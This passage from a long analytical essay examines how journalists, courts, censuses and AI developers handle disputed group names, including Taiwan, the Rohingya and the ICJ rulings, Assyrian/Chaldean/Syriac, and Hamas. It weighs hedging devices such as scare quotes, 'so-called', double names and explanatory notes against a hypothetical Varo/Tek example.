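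The same guidelines also require quotation marks around "one country, two systems", Beijing's own formula for Hong Kong and its proposal for Taiwan, but forbid them around "one-China principle", which Beijing supports just as firmly. Nobody could tell from the punctuation alone that the government favours the first phrase and rejects the New Power Party. This fits well with Gutzmann and Stei's claim that quotation marks have no fixed extra meaning. Chinese readers presumably understand the marks because they already know the politics, but a foreign reader of a translated article might not.

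These documents prove what officials wanted the devices to do, but they are weaker evidence of how people in Taiwan react. CCAS's *China-Taiwan* reports that Lin Wei-chou, a senior legislator of Taiwan's Nationalist Party, responded to the list in 2017 by calling the ban on "Republic of China", Taiwan's official name, "overkill" and saying that the republic's existence was an established fact. He was objecting to the name's absence, which doesn't show whether he would have preferred to see it in quotation marks.

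### When the name belongs to a people

A dispute in northern Greece is closer to the Varo case than disputes over the title of a state or an office, because it concerns the name of an ethnic group. Greece regards Macedonia as a Greek region and its people as Greeks, and it recognises no Macedonian minority. Some Slavic-speaking citizens around the town of Florina call themselves ethnic Macedonians. In 1990 some of them tried to register an association called the Home of Macedonian Civilisation. The Greek courts refused because they believed its real purpose was to promote the idea of a Macedonian minority, which they saw as a threat to the country's territorial integrity. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the founders in 1998.

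Its judgment introduced the founders as people who "claim" to be of "Macedonian" ethnic origin, and put quotation marks around the adjective. The court was about to uphold the founders' rights, and it presumably hedged to avoid ruling on whether a Macedonian ethnic group exists in Greece, which it did not need to decide. The founders could still have found the wording grudging, because "claim" casts doubt and the quotation marks add to it. A Greek official could be content with both. Even a sympathetic text can sound like the opponent's when it relies on punctuation to stay neutral. "Who describe themselves as ethnic Macedonians" would have left the same question open while casting less doubt on the founders.

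Greece and North Macedonia resolved their own dispute another way, in the Prespa agreement of 2018, which gave North Macedonia its current name. The two governments acknowledged that they understand "Macedonian" differently and set out both meanings. The treaty serves as a one-time note, so each side can use the word without quotation marks or "so-called". It did not settle the position of the people around Florina, because it does not cover a minority inside Greece.

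Xinhua's rule for peoples inside China differs from its rule for Taiwan's offices. Journalists may print the contested name, but the list restricts the noun after it. They may call a branch of an official nationality *ren*, "people", but never *zu*, the term for a nationality. The Mosuo are therefore *Mosuo ren* in the news agency's reports, as they are in Yunnan's official usage. For Taiwan's indigenous peoples, the list rejects *yuanzhumin*, "original inhabitants", the usual collective term in Taiwan, but allows the names of single peoples, such as the Amis and the Atayal, again with *ren*. Formal state documents still class them all as one nationality, the Gaoshan.

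*Mosuo ren* is closer to "Islamic State group" than to scare quotes. Both leave the name unmarked and follow it with a plain noun that doesn't grant the status its bearers want. A foreign reader would see nothing wrong with *Mosuo ren*, but Mosuo campaigners were asking for *zu*, so they see the polite noun as a refusal. "Group" works for the BBC because hardly anyone outside the organisation believed that it was a state. With the Varo, the dispute is about whether they are a people or a branch of the Tek, so replacing "so-called Varo" with "the Varo people" or "the Varo branch of the Tek" gives one side what it wants. A reporter can at least postpone that choice by writing "twelve Varo men".

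## Disputes over double names and attribution

Full attribution should cause fewer disputes than "so-called" or scare quotes, because readers can see who uses the name and don't have to guess. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from western Myanmar, are a good test case because officials, judges and journalists have used almost every available wording for them.

### "Rohingya" and "Bengali"

"Rohingya" is the name that a group from Rakhine State, formerly Arakan, on the border with Bangladesh, uses for itself. They take it to mean that Arakan is their home. Francis Buchanan, a Scottish surgeon, wrote in 1799 that Muslims long settled in Arakan called themselves "Rooinga". Opponents of the name argue that British colonial censuses didn't list it, and that it spread as a political label only after Burma became independent in 1948.

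Some Rohingya also want the name to carry official status. *Justice and Accountability for the Rohingya in 2026*, an analysis published by the Arakan Rohingya National Organisation, lists seven priorities, beginning with recognition as an indigenous ethnic group of Arakan. A foreign journalist who writes "Rohingya" hasn't endorsed that demand by using the name, but a Burmese official may suspect that they have.

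Myanmar's governments have mostly preferred to call the Rohingya "Bengali", which implies that they belong in neighbouring Bangladesh. *Rohingya crisis remains unresolved as ICJ rules on Myanmar* (2026) explains that the government has long seen them as illegal migrants from Bangladesh and denied them citizenship, although their families have lived in Myanmar for generations. In the 2014 census, enumerators would not record anyone as Rohingya and left households that insisted on the name, and about a million people in Rakhine went uncounted.

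Unlike "Qadiani", "Bengali" isn't derogatory. More than 200 million people in Bangladesh and India call themselves Bengali. The objection is to calling the Rohingya Bengali, and a writer couldn't learn that from a dictionary label such as "disapproving".

Bangladesh also objects to "Bengali", because the word implies that the refugees in its camps have come home, whereas Bangladesh regards them as Myanmar's people. According to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026), neither country gives them citizenship. A writer who prints "Bengali" for balance therefore offends Bangladesh's government as well as the Rohingya.

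### The Court's note

In November 2019 The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. It asked for urgent measures to protect "the Rohingya group". The judges had to call the group something to grant these measures, though they hadn't yet heard full argument about who its members were.

The International Court of Justice's order *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2020) deals with the name in two short paragraphs. Paragraph 14 quotes both positions from a 2016 report by the UN's human rights chief. According to the report, Rohingya Muslims identify themselves as a distinct ethnic group with their own language and culture, and claim a long connection to Rakhine. Successive governments of Myanmar have rejected these claims and left the Rohingya off the list of recognised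 ethnic groups. In paragraph 15, the court explains that it uses "Rohingya" to mean the people who identify themselves by that name and who claim long-standing ties to Rakhine.

The note is narrower than the UN report it follows. It omits the language, the culture and the words "distinct ethnic group", and doesn't mention religion. It keeps the noun "group", which the Genocide Convention also uses for the people it protects, and which doesn't specify what kind of group this is. It also states that Rakhine State forms part of Myanmar, which the quoted passage takes for granted.

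The quotation marks around "Rohingya" in paragraph 15 mark the word that the sentence explains; they aren't scare quotes. After that, the judges use the name without quotation marks, even when they tell Myanmar what to do "in relation to the members of the Rohingya group in its territory". Myanmar had to report on its treatment of a group whose name it did not accept. If the judges had written "the so-called Rohingya", a commander could have read the order as expressing doubt about whom it protected.

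The Court's note is close to the one suggested for the Varo article, but it identifies the Rohingya by their own account of themselves, while the Varo note uses the state's name for the people. Readers of the Court's note learn whom the order covers without seeing the external name, "Bengali". But anyone who quotes paragraph 15 without paragraph 14 leaves out the other side's position and the reason for the note.

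### What "self-identifies" conveys

The order treats chosen names unevenly. It says that the group "self-identifies" as Rohingya, which is true and which Myanmar's lawyers could hardly dispute, but it uses states' chosen names without comment. It opens by defining "The Gambia" and "Myanmar", each introduced by "hereinafter" after the state's full title. It does not say that Myanmar "self-identifies" as Myanmar, although the military government chose that name in 1989 and the United States officially went on saying "Burma".

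The reminder matters because, by Härtl's argument about relevance, writers have little reason to mention that people call themselves by their own name unless somebody disagrees. A newcomer who reads "the group that self-identifies as Rohingya" may conclude not only that the name is disputed but that nobody else uses it. That would be false, since the United Nations used the name, and so did The Gambia, whose case had the support of the 57 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

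Lawyers may understand "self-identifies" differently from newspaper readers. The UN committee on racial discrimination advised in 1990 that a person's membership of an ethnic group should normally depend on self-identification, and the International Labour Organization's convention on indigenous peoples calls self-identification a fundamental criterion. A reader who knows these texts will take "self-identifies" as evidence for the group's claim, but a newspaper reader may take it to mean "self-described", which is mild but leaves room for doubt.

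The order puts the dispute immediately before the note, which limits the damage. Readers of paragraph 14 already know that Myanmar's government is the party that disagrees, so they needn't assume that the scepticism is general. A journalist with less space could get the same result by writing "the Rohingya, whom Myanmar's government calls Bengali". This drops "self-identifies", uses the people's own name as the ordinary one, and attributes the objection to a particular government. It is less neutral than the Court's wording because the writer uses "Rohingya" without a hedge, but experiments on attribution suggest that many readers would pay little attention to the difference.

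For the Varo, the comparable choice is between "people who self-identify as Varo", which hedges only the name "Varo", and "Varo, whom the state registers as Eastern Tek", which attributes only the name "Eastern Tek". Only the full attribution in the table of devices covers both names.

### Official phrases that avoid both names

In June 2016 Myanmar's information ministry told state media to write "people who believe in Islam in Rakhine State" instead of "Rohingya" or "Bengali" during a visit by a UN investigator. The new civilian government, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, presented this as a way to calm tempers. Within weeks, Buddhist nationalists in Rakhine marched against the phrase and demanded "Bengali". They objected to the place name because using it seemed to concede that these Muslims belonged in Rakhine.

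An advisory commission led by Kofi Annan, a former UN secretary-general, adopted a similar wording in its 2017 report at Suu Kyi's request. The commission explained in an opening note that it would use neither name and would write "Muslims" or "the Muslim community in Rakhine" instead. Those terms would also cover the Kaman, another Muslim people in the state, whom Myanmar does recognise, so the commission had to define them to exclude the Kaman.

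The phrase also changes what the dispute seems to be about, because it presents a people who claim an ethnicity as a religious community. A government that denies the ethnicity would describe them the same way. The phrase is also accurate only while they live in Rakhine. The commission published its report in August 2017, and within months more than 700,000 of the people it described had fled to Bangladesh.

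The two sides referred to the group differently at the Court's main hearings in January 2026. The Gambia's justice minister, Dawda Jallow, told the judges that the case concerned "a real group of human beings", as UN News (2026) reports. Arab News' *Rohingya ‘targeted for destruction’ by Myanmar, Gambia tells ICJ* (2026) quotes his next words, "The Rohingya of Myanmar." With these words he asserted that the group exists, that this is its name and that it belongs to Myanmar. Ko Ko Hlaing, representing Myanmar, denied any intention to destroy or deport "this population", in a passage quoted by The Muslim News.

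| Wording | What it accepts | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The Rohingya of Myanmar | The name, the group and its home | Nothing |
| The group that self-identifies as Rohingya | That there is a group and that it uses this name | Whether the name is right |
| Muslims in Rakhine | Their religion and where they live | Ethnicity and origin |
| This population | That these people exist | Name, ethnicity, religion and home |
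| Former residents of Rakhine State | That they once lived there | Whether they belonged there |
| Bengali | An origin in Bengal | Any claim to be a people of Myanmar |

The fifth wording comes from *Rohingya crisis remains unresolved as ICJ rules on Myanmar*, which describes how Myanmar verified 308,797 people in the Bangladeshi camps as "former residents". It may be the most practical of the evasive phrases, because an official can use it to process someone's return without choosing a name for the person's group. But it suggests that the person's only tie to Rakhine is having once lived there.

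"This population" is the least informative substitute. A single use may be ordinary variation, since speakers don't repeat a name in every sentence, but over a whole speech the avoidance becomes conspicuous. At the first hearings in December 2019, reporters noticed that Suu Kyi said "Rohingya" only when naming Myanmar's enemy, an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army. She couldn't avoid the word there, but Myanmar wouldn't use it for the civilians.

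### The judgment of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. The finding changes what a note about self-identification can do, because the Genocide Convention protects only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups. The judges could not find genocide against people who shared only a name they had chosen. The Court's judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), has a separate part headed "The Rohingya as a protected group". An urgent order in 2020 hadn't required a final answer on whether the Rohingya were a protected group.

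The judgment's headings, which range from the historical treatment of the Rohingya to the burning of their villages, use "Rohingya" without quotation marks or attribution. The formal finding that the Court's president read out does the same. CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* quotes it as "genocide against the Rohingya group in northern Rakhine state". An explanatory note could still tell readers whom the word covers, but could no longer suggest that the judges had no view on whether the group existed.

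Aceris Law's summary of the case, *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), states as background, without attribution, that the Rohingya are a predominantly Muslim ethnic group with a distinct language and culture. The 2016 UN report had used nearly the same description but presented it as what the Rohingya said of themselves.

A court's recognition of the Rohingya does not mean that Myanmar recognises them. IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, lists what the judges ordered, including investigations, a safe return for the displaced and compensation. It does not list any order to add the Rohingya to the country's recognised ethnic groups or to call them by that name. A style guide can cite the judgment as evidence that a protected group exists, but not that the group is indigenous to Arakan.

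The judgment also uses double names, though for villages rather than people. Its headings refer to "Min Gyi (Tula Toli)", "Chut Pyin (Shuap Praung)" and "Inn Din (Aung Dung)", with the official name first and the Rohingya name in brackets. A heading that covers several of the massacres together drops the bracketed names to save space, leaving "Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu". Preferring the official names is practical, since they are the ones on Myanmar's maps, and does not indicate sympathy with the state that the Court was condemning.

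The headings of the judgment in the same case refer to "Myanmar's clearance operations", using the country's own name for its military campaign without quotation marks. The 2020 order had put quotation marks around the phrase when it summarised The Gambia's accusations, and Human Rights Watch still did so in 2026. CBS News used attribution, writing of "what it called a clearance campaign". Read alone, the judgment's heading could suggest mine removal, but the headings beneath it list deaths, sexual violence and attacks on children, so the Court had little need of quotation marks to distance itself from the army's phrase.

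### Assyrian/Chaldean/Syriac

Nobody seems to have proposed "Rohingya/Bengali" as a compromise, since the slash would give equal standing to a people's own name and an accusation against them. Double naming has had more success where all of the two or three names are ones that members of the group use for themselves.

One example is the naming of Christians from Iraq, Syria, Turkey and Iran whose churches use forms of Aramaic. Many members of the Church of the East call themselves Assyrian, many Chaldean Catholics say Chaldean, and many Syriac Orthodox say Syriac. Some in all three churches believe they form one Assyrian nation divided by religion, while others regard Chaldeans or Syriacs as a separate people.

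For the 2000 census, the United States Census Bureau counted 82,355 people in a combined category, "Assyrian/Chaldean/Syriac". The ancestry question had a blank space for the answer, so people could write only "Chaldean". The Bureau combined the names when it tabulated the results, so it reported anyone who wrote only "Chaldean" under two other names as well.

A joint category appealed to people who wanted one visible community, because one large number carries more weight with politicians than three small ones. Others wanted a single name, and two Syriac Orthodox archbishops in the United States declared their preference for "Syriac". Assyrian nationalists objected that the slash treated churches as if they were nations. Chaldeans who saw themselves as separate complained that it merged them with people whose identity they didn't share. The slash is as ambiguous here as in "Varo/Eastern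 Tek", but the ambiguity let the Bureau publish a total without ruling on how many peoples there were.

The three names are in alphabetical order. This rule is defensible because it doesn't depend on numbers, age or political influence, but it always puts "Assyrian" first. For the Varo it would produce "Eastern Tek/Varo", with the state's name first. An editor who adopts alphabetical order before looking at the names can at least show that they didn't choose which name came first.

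The Swedish double name *assyrier/syrianer* has a different origin. Syriac Orthodox refugees began to settle in Sweden in 1967, many of them in Södertälje, a town near Stockholm, and the authorities called them *assyrier*, "Assyrians". Many of the refugees, who called themselves *Suryoye* in their own language, protested against this name. They adopted the Swedish word *syrianer*, which avoids confusion with *syrier*, the word for citizens of Syria. Officials then began to write both names, separated by a slash.

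Swedish officials could use the double name to address everyone, but people didn't adopt it for themselves. The two sides founded separate national federations, and Södertälje has two well-known football clubs, Assyriska and Syrianska. The double name wouldn't help a reporter covering a match between them, because each club uses a different name. When a person or organisation has chosen one name, using that name is more accurate than using both.

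Iraq's lawmakers have tried two other forms. The interim constitution of 2004 used the compound "ChaldoAssyrians", which presents the two groups as one people. The permanent constitution of 2005 lists Chaldeans and Assyrians as separate nationalities. A writer who uses the American slash commits to very little by comparison, so people who want the state to confirm that they are one nation, or that they are not, will dislike the slash.

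### Who calls Hamas "terrorist"

Critics often complain that a writer who attributes a hostile label is refusing to make a claim, whereas the usual worry about a name is that using it may seem to accept one. After Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, the BBC did not call the attackers terrorists in its own voice but reported that the British government and others did. Its editorial guidelines advise journalists to attribute the word "terrorist" and to prefer precise words such as "bomber", "gunman" and "kidnapper".

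John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, defended the practice a few days later. He argued that "terrorist" is a loaded word that people apply to groups they disapprove of, and that it isn't the broadcaster's job to tell audiences whom to condemn. The BBC reported what had happened in detail and interviewed guests who used the word, so viewers could still judge for themselves.

Government ministers, the Chief Rabbi and several senior lawyers disagreed. They argued that the label was a matter of fact, because Britain had banned the whole of Hamas as a terrorist organisation in 2021. They also argued that the BBC was inconsistent, since its reports had used "terror" and "terrorist" more freely about attacks in Britain. This second argument resembles the complaint about the IRA and "so-called". It is harder to answer than the first, because audiences can infer something about a broadcaster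 that attributes the label for some killers but not for others.

The legal argument proves less than the critics wanted, because the British ban alone can't justify the sentence "Hamas is a terrorist organisation", though it may be justified on other grounds. A minister decides on a ban with Parliament's approval, and the ban binds people in Britain. Other states have made different decisions about Hamas, and they have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. "The British government has banned Hamas as a terrorist organisation" reports the decision exactly and is also true for listeners outside Britain.

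Coverage of the Rohingya judgment shows that an authoritative finding can weaken the case for attribution. WGCU's report first attributes "genocide" to the court, but a few paragraphs later uses the subheading "Genocidal campaign" without attribution. The judges had heard both sides, applied an agreed treaty definition and given a final ruling. Ministers who ban an organisation do none of these things, so the BBC had a better reason to keep attributing "terrorist" than journalists now have to keep attributing "genocide" in this case.

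Later in October 2023, after meeting Jewish community leaders, the BBC said that it had stopped using "militant" as its default description of Hamas. Where possible, it would describe the group as one proscribed as a terrorist organisation by the British government and others. Audiences would then regularly hear the attribution alongside the name. This didn't satisfy people who wanted the BBC to make the judgement itself, because any form of attribution leaves that judgement to others.

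The change also shows that the writer's own word needs as much thought as the one attributed to others. "Militant" was meant to be neutral, but beside an attributed "terrorist" it looked like the BBC's own, milder opinion. "Gunmen" describes what the attackers did and is less open to dispute.

### The Gulf of Mexico

A news agency can be punished for the name it puts first, even if it gives both. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The Associated Press told its journalists to keep the old name while acknowledging the new one. It explained that Trump's order applied only in the United States and that a global agency needs place names that audiences everywhere recognise. It accepted his other change, from Denali to Mount McKinley, because the mountain lies entirely within the country.

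The agency therefore applied the same rule to both names, based on who had authority over the place. It also told readers that Trump had renamed the gulf, but this did not satisfy the White House, because the agency still used the old name in its own voice. In February the White House began barring the agency's journalists from the Oval Office and other events until the agency adopted the new name.

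The Associated Press sued, and in April 2025 federal judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to stop excluding the agency because of its choice of words. A divided appeals panel suspended much of that order in June, letting officials keep the agency out of small spaces such as the Oval Office and Air Force One while the appeal continued. The full appeals court declined to intervene in July.

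A gulf has no name for itself, so the case can't show how a people would react to having its own name put second. It is a closer guide to how a government might react. If a reporter writes "Varo, whom the state registers as Eastern Tek", an official may refuse the next interview because the state's name, though correctly attributed, isn't the main one. The American judges were deciding whether the government could penalize the agency for its wording, not whether the wording was neutral.

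## What each device costs in words and clarity

"Police arrested twelve Varo men" has five words. Scare quotes around "Varo" add no words, "so-called" adds one, "Varo (officially Eastern Tek)" adds three, and "men from the group that calls itself Varo" adds six.

### When a note is shorter

If a device adds *k* words per mention, marking all *n* mentions of a group in an article adds *kn* words. A one-time note adds *c* words, however often the name appears. The note is shorter when *kn* > *c*, or *n* > *c*/*k*.

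A twenty-word note could read: *In this article, "the Varo" means the group that calls itself Varo and that the state registers as Eastern Tek.* The double name in brackets adds three words per mention, or 21 words over seven mentions, so the note is shorter from the seventh mention. The table gives the break-even points for this note and for one twice as long.

| Device at every mention | Words added each time | 20-word note is shorter from | 40-word note is shorter from |
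|---|---|---|---|
| Scare quotes | 0 | never | never |
| "So-called" | 1 | 21 mentions | 41 mentions |
| Double name with a slash | 2 | 11 | 21 |
| Double name in brackets | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Attribution of one name | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Attribution of both names | 14 | 2 | 3 |

The International Court of Justice used forty words for its note on "Rohingya" in 2020, and the first fifteen only introduce the definition. The name appears almost fifty more times in the order, almost forty of them outside quotations. A three-word addition at each of those forty would have added about 120 words, and a six-word attribution about 240. Using "so-called" each time would have added about forty, the same as the note, so the note saved no words over that more hostile device.

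The formula assumes that a writer marks every mention, but few do. In 2014, NPR, the American public radio network, put "so-called", "self-described" or "known as" before "Islamic State" on first reference only. A hedge used once adds only *k* words, so the double name in brackets adds three. The longer note is worth its extra seventeen words only if readers need to know who uses which name, or if "officially" would make them think that the state's name is the correct one.

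Even a short hedge can tire a regular audience when it is repeated for years. From 2011, NPR's style was to say at the top of a report that Myanmar is "also known as Burma". NPR's *Myanmar Is Also Known As Burma, But We Won't Keep Repeating That* (2015) describes emails that arrived within hours, sometimes minutes, asking it to stop because "We get it!" The editors defended the repetition by saying that weeks or months could pass without a report from the country. They dropped the requirement once they judged that very few people still needed the reminder.

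### One report, written twice

This report has 120 words and gives both names at each of its eight mentions of the Varo:

> Police arrested twelve Varo (officially Eastern Tek) men on Tuesday after a fight at the cattle market in Sarn. Witnesses said that Tek traders had refused to buy from a Varo (officially Eastern Tek) farmer. Two Varo (officially Eastern Tek) brothers and a Tek butcher went to hospital. The mayor, who is Tek, blamed Varo (officially Eastern Tek) politicians for stirring up trouble. A Varo (officially Eastern Tek) councillor replied that the police had not arrested any Tek. Varo (officially Eastern Tek) leaders have called a meeting for Friday, and Varo (officially Eastern Tek) shops in the town will stay closed until then. The police chief, who has a Varo (officially Eastern Tek) mother, asked both sides to keep calm.

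With one note, it has 116:

> *In this article, "the Varo" means the group that calls itself Varo and that the state registers as Eastern Tek.*
>
> Police arrested twelve Varo men on Tuesday after a fight at the cattle market in Sarn. Witnesses said that Tek traders had refused to buy from a Varo farmer. Two Varo brothers and a Tek butcher went to hospital. The mayor, who is Tek, blamed Varo politicians for stirring up trouble. A Varo councillor replied that the police had not arrested any Tek. Varo leaders have called a meeting for Friday, and Varo shops in the town will stay closed until then. The police chief, who has a Varo mother, asked both sides to keep calm.

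The note saves only four words, but it makes the two sides much easier to tell apart. In the first version, "Tek" occurs twelve times, eight times in the state's name for the Varo and four times for the other side in the fight. The councillor's complaint that police hadn't arrested any Tek looks false there, because the report has just described twelve prisoners as officially Eastern Tek. In the second version, "Tek" always means the other side after the note. The drawback is political, since an official would object that everyone in the story is Tek.

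Other ways of hedging the same report give these lengths:

| Version | Words |
|---|---|
| No hedge | 96 |
| Double name in brackets, first mention only | 99 |
| "So-called" at every mention | 104 |
| Both names attributed, first mention only | 110 |
| Twenty-word note | 116 |
| Double name in brackets at every mention | 120 |
| One name attributed at every mention | 144 |

For a report this short, the 110-word version probably strikes the best balance of length and clarity. It identifies who uses each name, as the note does, but within the story, where readers are less likely to skip it.

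A writer can also save words by using the name less often. NPR's managing editor for standards, Tony Cavin, suggests saying "the Pentagon" where possible, which adds no words and avoids choosing between "Department of Defense" and President Trump's new title for it, "Department of War" (McBride, 2026, *Secretary of War?*). The reporter in Sarn could similarly write "the suspects" after the first sentence. But the fight was between two groups, and dropping too many of the names would leave readers unsure who had fought whom.

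### When people hear the text

Quotation marks add no words in print, but they slowed people down in the reading experiment with the lottery story. Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people, may skip the marks or read them as more words than a double name adds. Eleven Ways' *How screen readers read special characters* (2023) tested three popular desktop programs at their default settings. NVDA skipped quotation marks, and VoiceOver only paused briefly. JAWS read them as "left quote" and "right quote", which would add four words to *twelve "Varo" men*. For single quotation marks, which many British headlines use, JAWS read each one as "apostrophe".

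The same article can therefore hedge the name for one blind reader and not for another. The user's own settings matter too, as the University of Michigan's *Understanding Screen Readers' Pronunciation of Punctuation* points out. Defaults that speak little punctuation make sense because too much of it can overwhelm new users and make a page harder to understand, as Léonie Watson explained in an email discussion archived as WebAIM's *The punctuation and typographic symbols that screen readers don't read* (2014).

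Double names are conveyed better when read aloud because they consist of words. JAWS announces both brackets, so "(officially Eastern Tek)" adds seven spoken words to "Varo" instead of three, while the other two programs only pause. All three programs say "slash". The test sentence for the slash was "Give him/her a prize", in which it separates two different people. Someone who hears "twelve Varo slash Eastern Tek men" could likewise think that police had arrested members of two groups. "Varo, also called Eastern Tek" prevents that mistake but is two words longer than "Varo/Eastern Tek".

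A radio newsreader has to convey quotation marks by voice. A broadcast-writing guide from UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, advises against saying "quote" and "unquote". Schlechtweg and Härtl (2019) found in *Do We Pronounce Quotation?* that people reading aloud lengthen quoted words, but a listener can't check the script to see whether a slightly longer "Varo" was a hedge, emphasis or hesitation.

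A one-time note works poorly in broadcasting. Listeners can't go back to a sentence they didn't understand, and they may be driving or cooking, as the University of Arkansas' *Broadcast Writing* warns. Television voice-overs usually last thirty seconds or less, according to the same textbook. At about 150 words a minute, a twenty-word note would take eight of those seconds. A hedge of one to six words at first mention is more practical, though presenters sometimes forget even that. An NPR presenter admitted to Mark Memmott, the network's standards editor, that "so-called" was sometimes left out before "Islamic State" in live broadcasts. Memmott thought people still knew which group was meant, though the omission removed the reservation about the name.

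### Headlines, search results and late arrivals

Human Rights Watch's November 2026 headline, "World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide", has seven words, and the Court's 2020 note is almost six times as long. No headline has room for such a note, so the headline writer has to pick a name and leave the explanation to the article. Scare quotes are tempting because they add only two characters, while the bracketed state name adds twenty-five, including spaces.

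Search engines shorten headlines further. Google cuts titles as needed, typically to fit the width of the device, and may build a title from headings or other text on the page, according to its *Influencing your title links in search results*. The effect of a cut depends on where the hedge stands. Cutting the last word of "Police arrested twelve men from the group that calls itself Varo" removes the name. A cut in the double name could leave "Varo (officially". "So-called" comes before the name, so a title cut at the end can't show the name without the hedge.

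The short extracts below the titles have the opposite problem: they can show the name without the note. Google creates them mainly from the content of the page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Search Result Snippets Generated Primarily From Page Content*. A search about shopping in Sarn might bring up only the sentence about Varo shops staying closed. Google also displays some extracts in a box above the other results, and its *Featured snippets and your website* explains that clicking on one typically takes readers straight to the relevant section. They may never scroll up to the note. Readers land at the top of the page instead if their browser doesn't support the jump or if Google can't tell where the extract comes from, according to a passage quoted in Schwartz's *Google launches featured snippet to web page content highlight feature*.

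The clumsy 120-word version works better for these readers because every sentence about the Varo contains both names. In a long article, a writer can compromise by repeating the three-word double name at the start of each section. Over six sections this adds eighteen words, fewer than the twenty-word note, and someone who starts reading at the fourth section has a fair chance of seeing it.

### What translation changes

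Translators can keep the number of words the same and still change what a hedge conveys. One German test sentence in Schlechtweg and Härtl's *The acoustics of name-informing quotation* (2020) uses a neutral *sogenannte* to introduce *Kutte*, the name of the garment that many monks wear. Their English version is "Many monks wear the so-called robe". German readers learn or recall a fairly rare word, but English readers already know "robe", so by Härtl's theory they should suspect that the garment isn't really a robe. "The garment known as a *Kutte*" would be safer, though it is a few words longer.

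A double name can also lose its meaning in translation. The Economist notes that "Burma" and "Myanmar" look very different in Roman script but sound nearly identical in Burmese, where one is the everyday form and the other the literary form. An English listener who hears "Myanmar, also known as Burma" learns that two names are in use. In Burmese, the phrase would give nearly the same name twice and could lose its hint of a political dispute.

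Hedges that depend on the speaker's voice may be lost when a machine translates speech. *Speech is More Than Words* (2024) examines whether translation systems use intonation, using English sentences whose meaning depends on how they are spoken. An interpreter, human or machine, who misses the stress on "Varo" will translate it as an ordinary name. "So-called" gives the interpreter a word to translate, though the nearest equivalent may be more or less hostile than the original.

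### Marking one side only

A word count also doesn't measure the effect of hedging one group's name and leaving the other's plain. If the reporter in Sarn put scare quotes around every "Varo", the report would still have 96 words. But the police chief would now have a "Varo" mother, and the farmer, the brothers and the shops would be "Varo" too, while the butcher, the traders and the mayor would still be plain Tek. The reporter would be hedging because of a dispute about self-government, but the quotes would cast doubt on the ancestry of people who may have no part in it.

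Putting "Tek" in quotation marks too would treat the two names equally, still without adding a word. But one word in eight would then be in quotation marks, and readers would have to guess what was wrong with each. The version with a note treats the two names alike after its first sentence and needs no quotation marks in the story itself.

Equal treatment doesn't end the complaints, because a plain name can offend people too. McBride quotes a listener who objected when NPR journalists said "secretary of war", calling it a fake title. A month earlier, another listener had complained that NPR kept saying "secretary of defense". NPR's guidance is to keep the older title and mention the new one when necessary. Listeners learn that both titles exist, but NPR uses only the first listener's preferred title by default.

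## How AI assistants are told to name groups, and what they do

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers one person at a time, whereas NPR chooses a title once for all its listeners. Users have often chosen a name already, with one asking about "the Varo" and another about "the Eastern Tek", and the assistant has to decide whether to repeat, change or explain the user's word. Both companies have published instructions that bear on this decision, and both have tested their models for political slant. The tests are mostly about American politics, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models handle the names of peoples.

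### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the document had been reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept the rule that models should approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but they must ask explicitly, because a model should not infer the request from a guess about what they would like to hear.

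By that rule, a user who writes "Eastern Tek" has not asked for the state's side. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a similar example from the new version of the spec. A user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. OpenAI approves an answer that gives the views of the decision's supporters and critics, and rejects one that opens by complaining that the conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs. A name is much weaker evidence of someone's politics than a declaration of party loyalty, since many people use the name they learned at school.

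The October 2025 version was more specific about vocabulary. On sensitive or controversial topics, OpenAI (2025) told its models to "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". The rule works well for "terrorist", which a model can attribute to a government. It is harder to apply to "Eastern Tek", which looks like an ordinary name to anyone outside the dispute. The rule doesn't mention "so-called", scare quotes or double names, so a model has to choose among them itself.

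Anthropic has a similar rule. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants on political topics, and one item is that Claude should "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". The list doesn't mention hedging devices either. The rule may be impossible to follow for the Varo, because each name is loaded for somebody.

Another item on Anthropic's list is that Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that the people who hold them would recognise and support. A speech for self-government would therefore have to use "Varo", since hardly any supporter would recognise a case for "Eastern Tek self-government" as their own. The two rules are compatible only if Claude treats a speech written for someone else differently from an explanation in its own voice.

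Anthropic puts these instructions in Claude's system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation on the company's website. The company warns that the method isn't foolproof. It also trains Claude on a longer statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, by learntechmaury, quotes the constitution's aim that people "across the political spectrum" should rightly see Claude as fair. That aim is easier to apply to taxes or abortion than to the Varo, because someone's place on the spectrum reveals little about whether they think the Varo are a people.

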